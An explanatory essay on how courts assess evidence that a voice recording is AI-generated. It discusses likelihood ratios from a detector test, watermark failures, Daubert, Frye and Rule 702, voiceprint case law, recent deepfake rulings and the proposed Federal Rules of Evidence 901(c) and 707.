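The laboratory considered two propositions: that the politician spoke the sentence between 0:12 and 0:19, or that software generated it in imitation of the politician's voice. The detector flagged the sentence as synthetic. To measure how strongly the flag supports either proposition, the laboratory sent genuine and synthetic sentences of similar length through the same messaging app, played them in the same kitchen and recorded them on the same model of phone. The detector flagged 340 of 500 synthetic sentences from five generators (68%) and 20 of 250 genuine sentences (8%). The flag is therefore about 8.5 times more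 probable if software generated the sentence than if the politician spoke it. Chance variation in the genuine sentences alone allows values from about 6 to 13. The figure falls to about 6 if there is an even chance that the forger used generator E, and to 1.5 if the forger certainly did, because the detector flagged only 12% of E's sentences. A generator outside the test could give a lower figure still. The provider's reader found no watermark in the disputed file, but it also found none in 100 marked sentences that the laboratory re-recorded in the same way, so its result supports neither proposition. The laboratory did not consider whether a human impersonator spoke the sentence or whether someone rearranged genuine phrases. The probability that the sentence is synthetic also depends on the other evidence in the case, so it cannot be read from the figure of 8.5 alone.

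## Defending the result in court

A judge decides whether the jury can hear that the flag is 8.5 times more probable for synthetic speech. Judges have been deciding whether to admit voice comparisons since the 1960s, but they have ruled on very few deepfakes.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because specialists had not generally accepted the technique. Some American states still require general acceptance. The Supreme Court replaced that requirement for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) with a broader inquiry. The judge asks whether anyone has tested the technique, how often it is wrong, whether it has been peer reviewed, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it.

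Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's evidence must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee that drafts these rules wanted the change because many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury, when they are questions of admissibility for the judge.

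Suppose a detector flags the kitchen recording, but the analyst has tested it only on studio speech. Under the amended rule, the judge must decide whether studio tests are a sufficient basis for an opinion about a re-recording before admitting the flag. The judge can't simply treat the mismatch as a question of weight and leave the other side to criticize it. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 3 from a well-matched test is weak evidence, but the method may still be reliable, so the weakness is mainly for the jury to consider. The judge can still exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

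Under the common law, judges in England and Wales ask whether the subject is outside a jury's ordinary experience, whether the witness is qualified, and whether the evidence has a sufficiently reliable basis. In *R v Robb* (1991), the Court of Appeal accepted a phonetician's evidence based on listening alone, although most of his colleagues thought acoustic measurements were also needed. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal took a stricter view of such evidence in *R v O'Doherty* (2002).

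In 2014, new guidelines gave criminal judges in England and Wales a list of factors to consider, including the quality of the data, the validity of the method and the margin of uncertainty. Enzinger and Morrison (2017) describe these factors as similar to the criteria in Rule 702 and *Daubert* in *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach*. Unlike the English factors, which guide a judge's assessment, Rule 702 sets conditions that a party has to prove.

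### Authenticating the recording

A party who offers a recording must also authenticate it, or show that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept the claim. The friend could testify that she recorded a voice message playing in the kitchen that evening. Her testimony would authenticate the file as a recording of a loudspeaker, but not as a recording of the politician.

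Rule 901(b)(5) allows anyone familiar with a voice to identify it, even from a recording. But listeners in the earlier cloning experiment usually thought a clone and its original were the same person. A close colleague of the politician might do better than those listeners, but could still authenticate a clone in good faith.

An expert opinion on whether the speech is synthetic must meet Rule 702, which is stricter than the standard for authenticating the recording. A judge can therefore find a recording authentic enough for the jury to hear but exclude an analyst's opinion about it as unreliable.

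### Voiceprints in American courts

Courts disagreed for decades about whether to admit examiners' comparisons of spectrograms. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published American rulings from 1967 to 1999, in which 22 admitted such evidence and 15 excluded it. The Supreme Court of Alaska allowed it in *State v. Coon* (1999), but a federal appeals court ruled against it in *United States v. Bahena* (2000). Both courts said that their rulings applied only to the case before them. Also in 2000, an appeals court held in *United States v. Drones* that a defence lawyer had not acted unreasonably by failing to call a voice expert, partly because the law was uncertain.

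In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), the defence offered testimony from an examiner who had listened to the recordings and compared spectrograms. After a long hearing, the judge excluded it because the method's error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions, and because researchers disagreed about its accuracy. The National Academy of Sciences committee had made much the same point about error rates in 1979. As of 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no reported case since *Angleton* in which spectrographic testimony had survived a *Daubert* challenge.

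In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded an expert's voice comparison because it found jurors "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves, so the expert would not help them. Morrison and Thompson object that ordinary listeners vary greatly in this ability and tend to overestimate it. Their objection is even stronger when the voice is a suspected clone.

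### The Zimmerman and Ahmed hearings

Before George Zimmerman's 2013 trial in Florida for killing Trayvon Martin, the parties disputed who was screaming in the background of a neighbour's emergency call. One prosecution expert concluded that it was not Zimmerman, and another attributed screams to Martin. Defence witnesses objected that a few seconds of distant screaming could not be reliably compared with ordinary speech. Judge Debra Nelson held a *Frye* hearing and excluded both experts because she found no evidence that their techniques had been tested and shown to be reliable.

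The jury still heard the call, and relatives of both men testified about whose voice they recognized. When a court excludes an expert, jurors still have to decide who is speaking, and they may have to rely on lay opinions whose error rate nobody has measured either.

In *United States v. Ahmed*, a terrorism prosecution in New York, the prosecution's practitioner combined listening and acoustic measurements with an automatic speaker recognition system. The court held an extensive *Daubert* hearing in April 2015, but the case ended in a plea deal before the judge ruled, so it is not a precedent for or against automatic systems.

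Morrison and Thompson used the hearing to set out what a court should ask about such testimony, including whether the data suited the case, how often the method was wrong, and what the practitioner had done to limit bias. Morrison had advised one of the defendants and so was not a neutral observer.

### A tax fraud trial in New South Wales

Australia's Uniform Evidence Acts require an expert to have "specialized knowledge" based on training, study or experience, but they don't require courts to ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method and shown that it works.

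In a 2012 trial in New South Wales, prosecutors accused a woman of filing false tax returns through an automated telephone line. Their voice examiner compared the calls with the defendant's police interview. The examiner noted that both voices had a pitch of a little over 200 Hz and an unusual vowel in "no", which she judged by ear and from spectrograms. She reported substantial similarities but no test of how often her conclusions were correct. For that reason, the defence asked the judge to exclude her evidence.

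The judge admitted the evidence because another court had accepted spectrographic evidence in *R v Gilmore* in 1977. That court had relied largely on American rulings from earlier in the 1970s. By 2012, American courts had mostly turned against the method, but the Australian precedent still stood.

Enzinger and Morrison later tested the features the examiner had used. They used recordings of other Australian women to simulate the telephone line and the interview room, and built a statistical system that used only the pitch and vowel in "no". They ran 86 same-speaker and 4,628 different-speaker comparisons.

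| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Pitch and the vowel in "no" | 0.834 |
| Automatic system | 0.401 |
| Both combined | 0.360 |

The Cllr was so close to 1 that the features were of little use under these conditions. The examiner herself had described the pitch as normal to slightly high for a woman, and a match on a common pitch is weak evidence.

The study did not test the examiner, who might have noticed things the measurements missed. The simulated calls also contained a median of three examples of "no", compared with 15 in the call they were modelled on, so the features may have been somewhat more useful in the real case. Morrison had testified for the defence at the trial. Still, the examiner should have had to show that her method worked, and she offered no evidence that it did.

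### What courts have done with deepfakes

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a flat voice, little facial expression and repeated movements. In September 2025 she found, without needing a detector, that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes, and she dismissed the case as a sanction. However, a more convincing fake would have fewer visible defects, and an audio recording would have none.

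In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the defence in a Washington State murder case offered a phone video sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded the sharpened version under *Frye* because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the tool. An analyst who cleans a noisy recording with a neural network before playing it in court could face the same objection.

Such disputes are still rare in the record. As of November 2025, the federal committee's reporter had found no reported case that discussed a deepfake offered as evidence, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026). *Mendones* doesn't contradict this, because it was an order from a state trial court. An analyst is therefore unlikely to find an established precedent on detector scores or watermark readings.

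The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges early in 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 judges, or 45%, responded. Of these, 15 said a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen this only once.

The survey can't count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public when another court sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

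### Proposed Rule 901(c)

The federal committee has drafted a rule for disputes about deepfakes but has not approved it. Under the draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims that AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree with the claim. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, a witness's word will not usually be enough to meet this burden, because an honest witness can be fooled.

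Suppose an opponent offers the kitchen recording as the politician's own words, and the politician's lawyer challenges it with the detector's flag. With an LR of 8.5, someone would now think the speech was more likely synthetic than not if they had already put the chance of that above about 10.5%. If the forger used generator E, the LR would be only 1.5, and the starting probability would have to exceed 40%. Judges don't usually calculate this way, but the figures show why the flag needs support from other evidence.

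The committee's reporter has also proposed eight facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, unexplained compression artefacts and the absence of the original file. Messaging apps and re-recording routinely produce all three, so they could be true of the kitchen recording even if the politician spoke every word. Other facts on the list, such as independent evidence that contradicts the recording, are more useful here.

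At the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. She also said that no universal check exists, because each company has its own watermarking system. That point also applies to audio. In published tests, current speech detectors still do much better than guessing in many conditions, so the tests don't support extending her prediction about images to them. The tests do support her broader warning that courts can't rely on detection alone.

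### Proposed Rule 707

A party could also offer a machine's output without an expert. For example, a lawyer might print the result from a provider's checking page and have an assistant confirm uploading the file. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate such output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. A court could accept that the page really displayed the result without examining how often the page is wrong on re-recorded speech.

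The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output offered without an expert, if it would count as expert evidence coming from a person. The committee published the first version in August 2025, and Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised draft covers only "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

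Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. If nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually exclude its results, but an expert could overcome this by showing how its developers trained it and that its error rate is low. This standard is sensible for neural detectors because anyone with suitable recordings can count the errors, even though the developers may not know which trace produced a score.

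Neither rule is in force. In May 2026 the committee declined to advance either one and decided to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. An analyst preparing a federal case now has to work with the current Rules 702 and 901.

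### Would the kitchen results be admissible?

The model report gave a detector result and a watermark result. A judge who asked the *Daubert* questions about them might hear these answers:

| Question | Detector's flag | Watermark reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it under these conditions? | Yes, on 750 sentences re-recorded in the kitchen | Only on 100 marked sentences |
| How often is it wrong? | It flagged 8% of genuine sentences and missed 32% of synthetic ones | It missed all 100 marks, and its false positive rate is unknown |
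| Do specialists accept it? | They use detectors, but have no established framework for casework | There is no agreed test for re-recorded speech |
| Can the other side check it? | Yes, if it can run the same version on the test files | Only if the provider allows access to its reader |

The flag has a fair chance of being admitted under Rule 702. The opponent's best objection is that the forger may have used a generator that wasn't in the test, so the 32% miss rate may not apply. The analyst should volunteer this and point out that the 8% false positive rate still applies.

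A *Frye* court might exclude the flag despite the good test. An opponent could quote the York and Metropolitan Police researchers on the lack of a validated framework. The analyst could reply that calibration and likelihood ratios have a long history in speaker comparison. The outcome may depend on whether the judge looks for acceptance of the general method or of this kind of detector.

The court should not admit the missing watermark as evidence of human speech, because the provider's watermark reader also missed every watermarked test sentence. The test is still useful for rebutting a claim that the reader's result rules out AI-generated speech.

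If the watermark reader had found a mark, the analyst would also need to re-record unmarked speech to measure how often the reader wrongly finds one. A provider's stated false positive rate is not enough, because a codec can sharply raise the actual rate, as EnCodec did for AudioSeal. The *Angleton* objection that error rates vary with conditions therefore applies to watermarks too.

### Access to proprietary detectors

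Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details of their tools secret, since disclosure could help people remove or forge marks. But an opposing party who can't examine a tool has to rely on its owner's claims about how well it works.

One possible compromise is for a court to give the defendant access to a speech detector's source code under a confidentiality order. A New Jersey appeals court did this in *State v. Pickett* (2021) for TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. Source code alone would reveal little about the detector's error rate, however, because most of what a neural network has learned is in its numerical weights, and even those are hard to interpret.

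Being able to test the system is more valuable. The opponent needs the version that produced the disputed result, its raw scores and permission to submit many recordings. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges should consider whether opponents and independent evaluators can use the system, for example through research licences. A checking page that gives only a verdict still allows some testing, because anyone can submit recordings of known origin and count the errors. But the provider may update it before the trial, so the analyst should run the test files on the same day as the disputed recording and save every result.

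In an American criminal case, a laboratory must also consider who will testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses by presenting an absent analyst's statements as the basis for an opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may even rely on such statements, and that most seem to say no. If one person re-recorded the test files and another ran the detector, they may both need to be available for cross-examination.

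### False claims that genuine evidence is fake

Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is a deepfake. Lawyers call the advantage gained from such doubt the "liar's dividend". In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. A California judge called the argument "deeply troubling", because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had said in public.

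Courts already have ways to deal with unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court reversed the judgment the defendant had won. But in another American trial, the court let the defence ask an agent whether AI had manipulated a video, even though the lawyer had no evidence that it had. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) proposes new jury instructions to deal with such false claims.

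Detectors can make a false claim that a recording is fake look credible. Suppose five detectors each wrongly flag 8% of genuine recordings after re-recording, and their errors are independent. Then 34% of genuine recordings will get a flag from at least one detector. Someone who wants to discredit a recording can try all five and show the court only the results that flag it. Real detectors often share training data, so their errors will overlap and the figure will usually be lower. A judge should still ask which detectors a party tried and what result each one gave.

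Besides the original voice message, the best evidence of authenticity may come from someone who was in the room when the politician spoke. A second independent recording of the same event would be especially helpful, because a forger would have had to fake both consistently.

### Should courts admit imperfect evidence?

The main argument for admitting a weak result is that jurors may otherwise have to rely on their ears, which is worse. The cloning experiment showed that people who do so miss many clones. An accurately reported LR of 8.5, with the counts behind it, would give jurors information they can't get by listening. Exclusion can also harm defendants. In *Angleton*, the court excluded the defence's expert, and a defendant may need a detector to challenge a fabricated confession.

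Supporters of admission add that the other side can cross-examine the expert, call its own expert witness and point out the errors. This works less well when one side can't afford an expert. In the New South Wales tax case, the defence had an expert and made the right objection, but the jury still heard the untested opinion.

People who favour exclusion worry that jurors will trust a machine too much. Lawyers can't cross-examine a detector about how it reached its result, and a number may seem more certain than it is. Early rulings can also outlast the science behind them, as *Gilmore* did. If a court rules in 2026 that a detector is reliable, newer speech generators could make that ruling misleading by 2028.

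Even supporters of validation have disagreed about how much accuracy is enough. In 2017, Enzinger and Morrison wrote that they would not offer a court evidence from a system with a Cllr of 0.834. The 2021 consensus, which Morrison led, sets no limit stricter than 1. W2V2-AASIST's Cllr on re-recorded Bark fakes was 0.82, which is below 1 but close to the value Enzinger and Morrison rejected.

The consensus gives the better rule for deciding whether a method is valid, but the earlier caution is reasonable when a judge decides whether a valid result is worth hearing. A judge could require a test under the conditions of the case, meaningful access for the other side and a report of both error rates, and then admit the result even if its likelihood ratio is modest. The judge should exclude a more impressive score from studio recordings until someone has tested the detector on re-recordings.
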